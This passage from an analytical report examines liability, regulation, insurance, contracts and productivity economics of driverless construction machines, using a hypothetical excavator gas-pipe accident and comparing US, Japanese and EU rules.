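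American rules produce a similar result. The federal excavation standard requires employers to estimate where underground utilities are before digging, and to find their exact location as the digging gets close. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can cite several firms on a shared site, including the one that created the hazard, the one whose workers were in danger and the one in general control. OSHA's remit is worker safety, so it does not cover the garage.

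Workers' compensation affects who gets sued. It generally pays injured employees without proof of fault, and in return stops them from suing their employer. An injured pipe layer who wants more compensation therefore has a reason to sue the machine maker or software supplier. American courts disagree on whether software on its own counts as a product, so the outcome of a product liability claim against the software supplier may depend on the state.

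Under the model licensing law that Samsami examines, an engineer in "responsible charge" must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and must be able to answer questions about the decisions made. The American Society of Civil Engineers also holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. If software moved the trench to a new line and the engineer could not explain why, a licensing board could act against the engineer even if no rule on AI had been broken. But licensing law seldom covers decisions such as where to put the next bucketful, which the contractor usually makes.

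### Japan's zones and roles

Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT, has written safety rules specifically for automated sites. *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024) starts from the principle that the construction company bears primary responsibility for the site. The ministry says that before then, contractors had to explain their safety measures to the local labour standards office case by case.

The rules divide responsibility among four groups, although one firm may belong to several.

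| Group | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Makers and importers | Reduce the machine's risks to a tolerable level and explain those that remain |
| Sellers, lessors and hirers | Check the maker's information and pass it on |
| Contractors | Decide whether the machine suits the site, plan the work, set the zones and check that use stays safe |
| Users | Read the information and operate the machine accordingly |

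Neither sellers nor contractors may modify a machine or its program in a way that weakens the maker's safeguards without the maker's permission.

The site has up to three kinds of zone. Driverless machines work in an unmanned zone. A restricted zone surrounds it and is wide enough to contain a machine that behaves unexpectedly. People work in the manned zone outside. A strong barrier or suitable terrain can replace the restricted zone. The contractor may mark a relay area on the edge of the restricted zone for manned trucks to load or tip, but their drivers must stay in the cab and nobody may enter on foot. A machine that loses communication must stop, and may restart only after somebody has checked its surroundings.

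These zones might not have protected the pipe layer. The restricted zone covers only the area a machine might stray into, and burning gas can travel further. The rules do not specifically cover buried pipes, but they require a new risk assessment when a new hazard appears, which makes the late survey one of the contractor's tasks. The rules are a standard reference rather than a binding code, so a contractor may use other measures that reduce the risk equally well.

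The ministry planned to write version 2.0 after trying the rules on four real projects, but does not appear to have published it yet. In March 2026 it reported no serious accidents on its trial projects over two fiscal years, though there were too few projects to show that such accidents are rare. It said sites shared by people and driverless machines still needed study. An excavator that works without barriers, as Bedrock's does, would therefore fall outside the zone system.

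### Three European laws in transition

Most of the European Union's new rules on such machines do not yet apply in early December 2026.

| Rules | What they would affect on this site | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions at work | A camera that reads a supervisor's mood | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for the pipe layer and the neighbour | Products supplied or first used after 8 December 2026 |
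| Machinery Regulation | The excavator's design, controls and logs | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Software that assigns work according to individual behaviour | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery | Safety functions that use AI, such as detecting people | By 2 August 2028 |

The new product liability directive covers products supplied after 8 December. The original date was 9 December, which Product Law Perspective (2026) still gives, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed it. An excavator sold this week stays under the 1985 directive unless a later substantial modification or update brings it under the new one.

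### What the new product law would pay for

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable to individuals, not companies, for harm from defective products, including software. It covers injury and damage to private property, but not damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Of the $750,000, it could therefore cover the pipe layer's $400,000 and the neighbour's $60,000. Contract and negligence law would govern the other $290,000, for the gas pipe, the excavator and the delay.

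The claimants would still have to show that the machine was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The maker would argue that it was not defective because it followed its map perfectly. But the court must consider how other products foreseeably used with the machine affect it, and a construction machine will foreseeably receive incomplete maps. An excavator that treats ground left blank on the map as safe to dig looks much more defective than one that stops for a person to check.

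The surveyor's file is probably not a product, since it only records where a pipe lies. A hosted map service, however, may count as a "related service", and therefore as a component, if the excavator cannot dig without it. Its provider could then be liable alongside the machine maker, provided the maker supplied the service or agreed to its connection. The provider is not liable on this basis if the contractor chose the service and connected it without the maker's consent.

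The new directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the machine did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions.

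A maker found liable cannot reduce the pipe layer's compensation by pointing to the designer's unopened file. It has to pay in full and can then try to recover a share from others. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone that person is responsible for, can reduce the award.

### When a contractor becomes a manufacturer

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), treats a firm as a manufacturer if it builds a machine for its own use or substantially modifies one. A modification is substantial if the original maker did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that requires new protective measures. A contractor that fits its own automation kit to an ordinary excavator could therefore take on the duty to assess and certify the modified machine.

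The definition of machinery also includes several machines "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". A contractor that links an excavator, trucks and a roller through its own dispatch software may have built a new machine in the legal sense. It is unclear whether a loosely coordinated fleet meets that definition, so the contractor should settle the question with its suppliers before the fleet starts work.

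For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation requires an enclosed zone, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. It also requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations. The pipe layer's lawyer could argue that treating unknown ground as empty is such an error, and that the court should therefore presume a defect.

The AI Act will have little direct effect on the excavator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and requires the European Commission to add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains that this should spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment and that the protection will depend on what the Commission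 writes.

The same amendment redefined "safety component", and the new wording leaves it unclear whether the digging software qualifies. According to the amendment's introduction, software intended only for automation has no safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a failure in digging software plainly can do that. A program that compares each planned scoop with the map of buried pipes is much more clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

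### One platform, five legal positions

A contractor may buy many such functions in one package. Samsami imagines a contractor repairing a highway bridge with five AI agents from one supplier, and finds that each agent has a different legal position. The law supports the general argument, but some of the findings need qualifying.

| Function | Samsami's finding | Check against the law |
|---|---|---|
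| Checking documents against specifications | Transparency duties only | Correct if it deals directly with people or generates content |
| Rating the bridge's condition | Outside the EU's high-risk tier; American rules require a qualified inspector on site | Correct for a tool that only assesses |
| Allocating crews and scoring subcontractors | High risk, with no exemption | Correct only if it evaluates individual people |
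| Monitoring site safety | High risk, and its fatigue detector may be illegal | The ban on inferring emotions probably doesn't cover fatigue |
| Forecasting cost and schedule | No obligation | Staff training duties still apply |

Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI, covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list bridges, tunnels or buildings, and the 2026 amendment did not add them. Software used to decide whether a bridge is sound is therefore not classed as high-risk, although software used to rank the workers repairing it may be.

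The list's reference to gas supply does not cover the excavator, because digging near a pipe is not part of supplying gas. However, a system that closed the bridge to traffic based on its own rating could arguably count as a safety component in managing road traffic. Software outside the tier can still give rise to claims in negligence, contract and product liability.

Samsami goes too far in treating crew allocation as high risk "without argument". The rule covers allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A program that assigns the nearest available roller crew uses neither, and a score for a subcontracting company is not a profile of a person. The duties do not start until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

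Samsami considers the law on fatigue unresolved. The AI Act's introduction states fairly clearly that physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, and gives the detection of tired drivers as an example. A module that inferred anger or stress would be much riskier legally. Using the forecasting agent does create a small obligation, because the amended Act requires any organisation using AI at work to support its staff's understanding of AI.

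The five positions also mix European law with American bridge inspection rules, and no single bridge is subject to both. A contractor should still classify each function separately and record the date and the person responsible. In the gas case, that would mean separate entries for the digging software, the person detector and the tool that files surveys.

### What the contracts settle

Contracts will determine who finally pays most of the $290,000 that European product law doesn't cover. The contractor can probably claim extra time and money for the unexpected pipe if the client guaranteed its drawings, but probably not if the contractor accepted the risk of whatever lay underground.

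Software licences often cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. If the licence costs $30,000 a year, even a successful claim would leave the contractor $260,000 short. Many licences also exclude losses from delay. Neither term binds the pipe layer, who never signed the licence. The new European directive prevents contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and British law prevents them from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

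The designer's five-day review period shows how a sensible contract term can become dangerous after automation. Somebody might have told a human operator about the pipe, but the driverless excavator got no such warning, and the contract let it keep digging nearby for five days while the survey went unread. A better term would close the area around each new survey until somebody has reviewed the survey, and would name the person who may reopen the area. The contractor should also require notice of software updates and a right to copy the logs, because the supplier may otherwise refuse to share them after an accident.

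### Which insurance would respond

| Policy | What it would normally cover | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' liability or workers' compensation | The pipe layer's injury, through the employer | Claims against other firms |
| Contractor's public liability | The garage and the gas pipe | Professional errors, cyber incidents, some AI |
| Surveyor's and designer's professional indemnity | Losses from their negligent advice | Promises that go beyond reasonable care |
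| Plant insurance | The excavator | Modifications the insurer did not know about |
| Maker's product liability | Injury and damage from a defect | Purely financial loss |

Delay is the hardest loss to insure, and the contractor may have to bear that $150,000 itself. A claim can also go unpaid because two insurers each say the other's policy covers it. The public liability insurer may call the missing survey a professional error, while the professional indemnity insurer argues that careless digging caused the damage.

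AI exclusions add another gap in insurance cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Such an exclusion might not apply to an excavator's route planner, but could apply to a language-model agent that misfiled a surveyor's email. The contractor should ask the insurer in writing which systems the policy covers.

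The contractor should also tell the insurer that the machines run without operators. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, if an insurer would have charged more had it known a fact, it can reduce a claim payment in proportion, even if the customer made an honest mistake. If the contractor paid $20,000 and the proper premium was $40,000, the insurer could pay only $75,000 of the $150,000 for the garage and the gas pipe.

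### Reconstructing the decision

Most of these arguments depend on what the machine knew at 9.12.

| Record | What it would show in the gas case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The site model at 9.12, the date of each layer, and when the late survey arrived |
| Software version | Which release planned the scoop, and any recent change of settings |
| Limits | Where and how deep the machine could dig, and how it treated unsurveyed ground |
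| Action | The planned and actual paths of the bucket |
| Overrides | Warnings displayed, who dismissed them, and any stop command |

The contractor needs a saved copy of the site model as it was when the software made the decision, not a link to the current model, which will soon be updated to show the pipe. With that copy, an investigator can run the same software twice, once on the saved model and once with the late survey added. If the software avoids the pipe in the second run, the late survey contributed to the accident. If it still digs through the pipe, uploading the survey sooner would not have helped, and the supplier has much more to explain.

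The records required by law may not be enough to establish who is responsible. For new machines, the European Union will require a log of safety software versions and interventions, kept for five years after each upload. Self-learning machines must also allow recording of how their safety software makes decisions, but this data must be kept for only one year. Both records exist solely to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the regulation gives the contractor no right to them. A program that plans a machine's scoops may not count as safety software.

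An injured person normally has three years to start a claim under the new product law. If a pipe layer sues after 30 months, the maker may have deleted the decision data 18 months earlier. A court can order the maker to disclose only the evidence it still has, and it is unclear whether routine deletion would trigger the presumption of a defect.

Short records take up little space, so they are easy to keep for years. If a machine makes 1,000 decisions a day and each record takes 5 kilobytes, 200 working days produce about one gigabyte. Keeping these records for ten years would be sensible, since claims under the directive normally expire then. Camera footage takes far more space, so a contractor might keep it for a few weeks and preserve it after any accident, near miss or unexplained stop.

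### Blaming the supervisor

Suppose the excavator's supervisor was watching three machines under a site procedure in which the supervisor "confirms the ground is clear". After the accident, the contractor could cite that line to blame the supervisor. But the screen showed clear ground and no warning, and the supervisor had no access to the surveyor's folder. Blaming the supervisor would punish someone who could not have known the ground wasn't clear, and the next supervisor would still lack the same information.

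European machinery law will make it harder for manufacturers to argue that a supervisor should have prevented an accident. The supervisor's controls may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, so the supervisor cannot use them to correct a bad digging plan. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders. Designers must also avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which a manufacturer depends on if it expects a watchful supervisor to prevent accidents.

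The supervisor would deserve some of the blame if the screen had shown "new survey awaiting review" and the supervisor had dismissed it three times to keep up with the schedule. An investigator could replay the morning's events for ten other trained supervisors without telling them the outcome. If nine of them also let the machine dig, the fault lies mainly in the system.

### Should suppliers bear more?

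Suppliers know their software's weaknesses better than their customers do, and can correct a fault for everyone at once. Samsami finds that suppliers in this sector publish no failure rates, so contractors can hardly judge the risk they are accepting. Suppose a supplier could change its software to mark unsurveyed ground as "unknown" instead of "empty" for $200,000, or $400 for each of 500 machines. Without that change, every contractor would need to check daily for missing surveys, at perhaps $50 a day or $10,000 a year. The supplier should make the change, and greater liability would give it a reason to do so.

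The software supplier cannot phone the surveyor or walk the trench. If it had to pay for every accident, contractors would have less reason to keep their maps current, and careful contractors would subsidise careless ones through higher prices. Making the supplier liable also achieves little if it cannot pay. Under the new directive, the injured person can still claim from the machine maker, but the maker cannot recover the cost from a small software firm if their contract waives that right.

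It seems fairest to make each party pay for the faults it can prevent most cheaply. The supplier would pay for a dangerous default setting, and the contractor would pay for digging without reading the survey. Injured people should not have to wait for compensation while the two argue about their shares.

### The case against new layers of liability

The European Construction Industry Federation (FIEC), which represents contractors, opposes new layers of liability where authorities enforce existing law. Samsami reports that this position also depends on human experts being able to document, audit and trace the use of AI. FIEC has a financial interest in the matter because its members would pay for much of any new liability, but the gas case gives its position some support. Existing safety law already covers the contractor's failure, and the surveyor, the designer and the client can be liable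 for negligence. The European Commission also moved closer to FIEC's position in 2025, when it withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

The argument is weaker for older machines and when evidence is hard to obtain. A pipe layer hurt by an excavator sold in November 2026 cannot rely on the new directive's presumptions and may have to prove how the software failed without seeing its logs. Professional rules do not yet solve this problem. Since March 2026, the surveyors' body RICS has required its members and the firms it regulates to keep registers of AI risks, but Samsami notes that its standard does not specify what a register should contain.

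FIEC's condition therefore matters more than its objection. If contractors want existing law to be enough, they have to ensure that the records an injured person needs to use it are kept, including those their suppliers hold. A rule requiring decision records for every driverless machine, and access to them after an injury, would make the existing grounds of liability work much better without adding new ones.

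## What automation saves and what it costs

Supervisors, decision records and extra insurance all cost money, so a contractor needs to know whether driverless machines save more than they add. Published claims often count the operators who have left the cabs and nobody else. A better measure is

hours worked by everyone involved ÷ amount of work that passes inspection,

for the same task in similar ground and weather, including hours lost to stoppages and rework.

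Suppose five people compact 2,000 m² of ground in a ten-hour day, using 50 hours of labour. If a driverless roller replaces one of them, the other four still work 40 hours. A technician spends three hours on the roller, and the crew spends a total of five hours re-rolling a strip that failed its density test, which brings the total to 48 hours. Cutting the crew by a fifth has therefore reduced labour by only 4 percent.

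### One controller instead of 11 people

Kajima's award entry for the driverless trucks at Naruse Dam reports that one controller ran up to seven of them, while the conventional method would have needed 11 people. In that method, trucks drive all the way to the mixing plant, but at Naruse a conveyor carried the material about 800 m from the plant to the dam, and the driverless trucks covered only the last stretch.

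Manned trucks could have used the same conveyor. If seven of them had done the job with one driver each, the conveyor would account for four of the ten people saved and driverless operation for six. This split is rough because the driverless trucks also saved distance by reversing, and a manned fleet might have needed an extra truck.

Kajima counts only the controller's labour, although somebody also had to maintain the trucks, the conveyor and the software. On the busiest day the trucks ran for about four hours, so ten fewer people would have saved about 40 hours of labour. Two technicians looking after the equipment for a ten-hour day would add back 20 hours, half of that saving.

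### A roller with less downtime

According to Fast Company, a Crewline customer in Texas says its roller's downtime fell from six hours a day to under one, nearly doubling the machine's productive hours. The figures cover one machine for 30 days and fit a working day of about 12 hours, in which productive time would rise from six hours to 11.

The benefit of automation depends on why the roller was originally idle. Crewline's chief executive says operators often fail to turn up. If the six hours included such absences, a reliable operator would have removed much of the downtime too. If the roller was waiting for the bulldozer to prepare the ground, software could not have helped, because a person still drives the bulldozer. A roller that keeps moving over finished ground looks productive but adds nothing, so the contractor should compare the area that passed its density tests each day.

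### Develon's 20 percent

Korean news reports give different productivity figures for the driverless Develon excavator in Switzerland. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that it could raise productivity by about 120 percent, or to 2.2 times the output of a manned machine. ZDNet Korea (2026) gave average productivity as about 120 percent of manned operation, or 1.2 times. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because *3m 깊이 토목공사 척척 ‘22톤 무인 굴착기’…HD현대, 첫 현장 투입* (권, 2026) reports the company's explanation that productivity rises by about 20 percent. HD Hyundai XiteSolution's own web page about the delivery (2026) gives no productivity figure.

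Two months later, the figure promised in the European publicity was 30 percent, according to Hub-4. That number may come from Gravis Robotics, which had advertised "up to 30% faster" work on high-volume tasks, according to Equipment World's *Gravis Robotics Can Turn Any Earthmoving Machine into a Robot*. "Up to" means that 30 percent is the best case, not an average.

None of these reports describes the operator used for comparison. The maker's earlier prototype achieved 90 percent of the hourly output of its best operators, who had more than 20 years' experience, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Unmanned Excavators Choosing Ground Even in Heavy Rain*. If an average operator manages 75 percent of an expert's output, a machine that manages 90 percent could be reported as 20 percent better than an operator or 10 percent worse, depending on which operator it was compared with.

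In a two-day trial at a British quarry, a Develon excavator with Gravis equipment averaged 133 cycles an hour against a target of 100, according to Construction Briefing's *Holcim UK trials AI-powered autonomous technology*. This doesn't show that the excavator was faster than an operator, who might also have beaten the target.

### Stoppages and rework

In ENR's *What 5,000 Autonomous Hours in Heavy Industry Taught Us*, Rishabh Aggarwal, who runs the American firm Raise Robotics, describes how cold weather stopped one of its robots while it was marking positions for façade panels on an eighth floor in Austin. At about −5 °C, the lubricant in the robot's arm stiffened, and the arm kept stopping because the force sensors registered the resistance as a collision. Engineers spent two to three hours recovering the robot. The firm then replaced that type of arm across its fleet, an expense that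 a comparison of marking speeds would leave out.

Manual work has hidden costs too. A glazing contractor that later hired Raise told Construction Owners that marking two floors by hand had led to $100,000 to $130,000 of rework. Leaving out that cost would understate the robot's value, but the crews might also have made fewer mistakes on later floors after learning from the first two.

### How long a project has to be

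Suppose a contractor fits driverless kits to four earthmoving machines. With operators, who cost $60 an hour, each machine works 200 hours a month. Without operators, each works 250 hours, because it can start earlier, finish later and run without breaks. The contractor would otherwise have hired another machine and operator for the extra hours, and saves $100 per extra hour after fuel and wear.

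| Item | Set-up | Each month |
|---|---|---|
| Kits for four machines | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Wireless network | $40,000 | $3,000 |
| Mapping and boundaries | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Trial with operators in the cabs | $50,000 | – |
| Supervisor, 250 hours at $60 | – | $15,000 |
| Extra insurance | – | $2,000 |
| Repairs and call-outs | – | $4,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$120,000** | **$48,000** |
| Operator hours saved, 800 at $60 | – | $48,000 |
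| Extra machine hours, 200 at $100 | – | $20,000 |
| **Total saving** | – | **$68,000** |

All these figures are invented, but two have some basis. Bedrock Robotics says it can install its equipment in a day without permanent changes to the machine, so fitting should be fairly cheap. Crewline charges a fixed monthly rate per machine, according to Preqin, and Fast Company values Crewline's waiting list of 241 firms at over $26 million a year. That is about $9,000 a month per firm, which would fit a monthly rate of $5,000 per machine if the average firm wanted about two machines.

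The monthly gain is $20,000, so the contractor recovers the set-up cost after six months. A three-month project loses $60,000, while a one-year project gains $120,000 and a two-year project gains $360,000. The savings on operators' wages only just cover the running costs, so the whole gain comes from longer working days. On a site where noise limits or traffic rules rule out longer days, the same machines may take years to pay for themselves.

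| Case | Monthly gain | Set-up cost | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four machines, longer days | $20,000 | $120,000 | 6 months |
| Four machines, normal days | $3,000 | $120,000 | 40 months |
| Four machines, longer days, two supervisors | $5,000 | $120,000 | 24 months |
| Eight machines, longer days, one supervisor | $62,000 | $180,000 | 3 months |

Eight machines break even much sooner because they share the network, the map and the supervisor, provided one person can safely supervise them all. Repetitive work also shortens the time to break even. If the haul roads change so often that mapping costs $14,000 a month instead of $4,000, four machines take a year to break even. If a contractor moves to a similar site and can reuse enough equipment and test results to cut the set-up cost to $50,000, it breaks even there in two and a half months. A small builder with a different job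 every few weeks can't spread the costs this way.

Small firms can still save labour with simpler tools. In Japan, smaller contractors (those in the ministry's grade C for general civil works) ran 69 of the 111 projects that used site data to adjust crews and trucks, according to *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました*. On the paving job described earlier, truck tracking cut coordination work from 12 person-days to six. The saving is modest, but the ministry specifies which task it covers.

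### Why a faster machine may not shorten the project

Suppose an excavator digs a 600 m drain trench at 30 m a day, and a pipe crew starts a day later and lays 20 m a day. Digging takes 20 days, and the crew finishes on day 31. If the excavator works 20 percent faster, digging takes less than 17 days, but the crew still finishes on day 31.

The contractor can return the excavator three days sooner, which saves some hire charges. But the longest stretch of open trench grows from 220 m to nearly 290 m, and somebody has to keep it safe. If the pipe crew worked 20 percent faster instead, the job would end five days sooner. The pipe crew limits the pace of the whole job, so speeding up any other step mostly creates more waiting.

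Earthwork can itself be the bottleneck because, as Bedrock points out, concrete, steel and other later work cannot begin until it is finished. If earthwork takes the first 100 days of a 500-day project, machines that work 20 percent faster finish it in 83 days. That can end the project 17 days sooner, a gain of about 3 percent, but the completion date doesn't change if the concrete crew is busy elsewhere until day 100.

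In the paving job, tracking also reduced the time trucks spent waiting to load. A contractor should look for waits like these before paying for a faster machine, since removing them may cost much less.

### Weak productivity in construction

The whole construction industry has improved very little, which bottlenecks on single projects cannot explain. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) cites estimates that American construction productivity rose only about 10 percent between 1947 and 2010. Goldman Sachs calculates that construction output per unit of labour has fallen 0.6 percent a year since 1965, while productivity in the wider economy has grown about 1.6 percent a year. Over 60 years, those rates would leave construction about 30 percent less productive and the wider economy about 2.6 times as productive.

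Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, put value added per construction worker in 2020 about 40 percent below its 1970 level. Construction output is hard to measure, because a modern house is better than one from 1970 and statisticians have to separate quality from price. Goolsbee and Syverson conclude that measurement error is probably not the only cause of the decline. They also find that states with more productive construction sectors do not gain a larger share of the work, and may lose some. In most industries, efficient producers take work from inefficient ones, but this seems to happen less in construction.

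D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, suggest that land-use rules are an important cause of the stagnation. The number of homes built per worker barely changed from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly until 1970 and then fell sharply. In their model, local rules keep projects small, which keeps firms small and gives them less reason to invest in technology. They roughly estimate that American housebuilders would be about 60 percent more productive if their firms had the same range of sizes as manufacturers, assuming that half of the link between size and productivity is causal.

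The break-even example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. A $120,000 set-up cost that makes sense for a dam can't pay for itself on a plot of six houses. If small projects are a main cause of weak productivity, driverless machines will help most on large sites, which are already the easiest to run efficiently.

### Workers, shortages and wages

Suppliers often present automation as an answer to labour shortages. In South Korea, forecasters expected demand for about 1.71 million skilled construction workers in 2026 but a supply of 1.42 million, according to iNews24 (2026). Workers there were 51.7 years old on average in 2025, and 28 percent were 60 or over.

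Some American figures are less convincing. Bedrock says 20 percent of construction workers are over 55 and also cites estimates that more than 40 percent of the industry will retire within five years. For both to be true, a great many people would have to retire before 60. The shortage may well be real, but the retirement estimate is a poor basis for a contractor's investment.

A shortage also depends on pay. In the break-even example, raising the operators' pay from $60 to $70 an hour to attract more of them would cost $8,000 a month. Four machines would then break even in just over four months instead of six, so the higher wages that operators can win in a shortage also give contractors a stronger reason to replace them.

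The four driverless machines replace 800 hours of operators' work and also 200 hours by a hired driver. They create 250 hours of supervision, plus some mapping and repair work. Contractors who cannot find drivers may use the machines to take on projects they would have turned down, but if drivers are available, some will lose work. In Puerto Rico, one operator already supervises three rollers on a new runway (Raczon, 2026, *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites*).

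Evidence on wages is much thinner. The claims for the trucks, the roller and the excavator include no pay figures or information about what happened to individual operators. Partial automation could reduce the value of experience. Before selling fully driverless machines, Korean makers are selling aids that help novices approach an expert's quality. Japan's ministry hopes to make new dredger operators 30 to 50 percent more efficient while halving the number of crane operators. Such changes might raise new operators' pay and reduce the premium experts earn.

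Automation could also make it harder to train workers. Bedrock says it typically takes five years or more to master an excavator. Operating a roller is simpler, and new workers can learn how a site runs while doing it. If contractors automate the rollers first, they may need another way to train the people who will later run excavators or supervise fleets.

Surveys of "robotics" are little help in measuring what automation saves or costs. Contractor magazine reports that 79 percent of contractors in a BuiltWorlds survey used robots on site in 2026, up from 29 percent in 2025. More named accuracy as a benefit (75 percent) than reduced manual effort (63 percent). The most widely adopted supplier was Boston Dynamics, best known for a four-legged robot that sites use mainly for scanning and inspection, so much of the increase may not have replaced operators.

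### Who gains under each contract

Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. The contractor in the example would keep the $120,000 gain on a one-year project and bear the $60,000 loss if the project ended after three months. The client may benefit from an earlier finish, and from lower bids on later projects once competitors have bought similar machines.

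Under a cost-plus contract, the client pays the actual costs plus a fee, so the client receives any saving and bears any loss. If the fee is 8 percent of costs, saving $120,000 cuts the contractor's fee by $9,600, which discourages the contractor from pursuing the saving. A fixed fee removes that penalty, and an agreed share of any saving gives the contractor an incentive to reduce costs. The client should also ask who will benefit from the $120,000 set-up, because the contractor can reuse some of the tests and equipment on its next project.

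A subcontractor paid by the cubic metre gains from digging faster even if the pipe crew can't keep up. The main contractor then pays to protect the longer open trench. Holding back part of the payment until the pipe crew can start would give the subcontractor a reason to match that crew's pace.

Automation also changes who pays for bad weather. In a wet month, a contractor can send hourly-paid operators home, so the operators bear part of the cost, but the contractor must still pay $20,000 to rent the four kits. A supplier paid for each cubic metre that passes inspection would share the weather risk, but would probably charge more.

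Public clients can also influence which savings matter. Japan's ministry found that contractors used precast concrete for 95 percent of small structures but 13 percent of large ones, mainly because large parts cost more. From fiscal 2026 it is comparing methods for large structures on labour, safety and environmental effects as well as price. A similar rule for earthmoving would let a bidder with a smaller crew win without being the cheapest, but the ministry would need to count technicians and supervisors as part of the crew.
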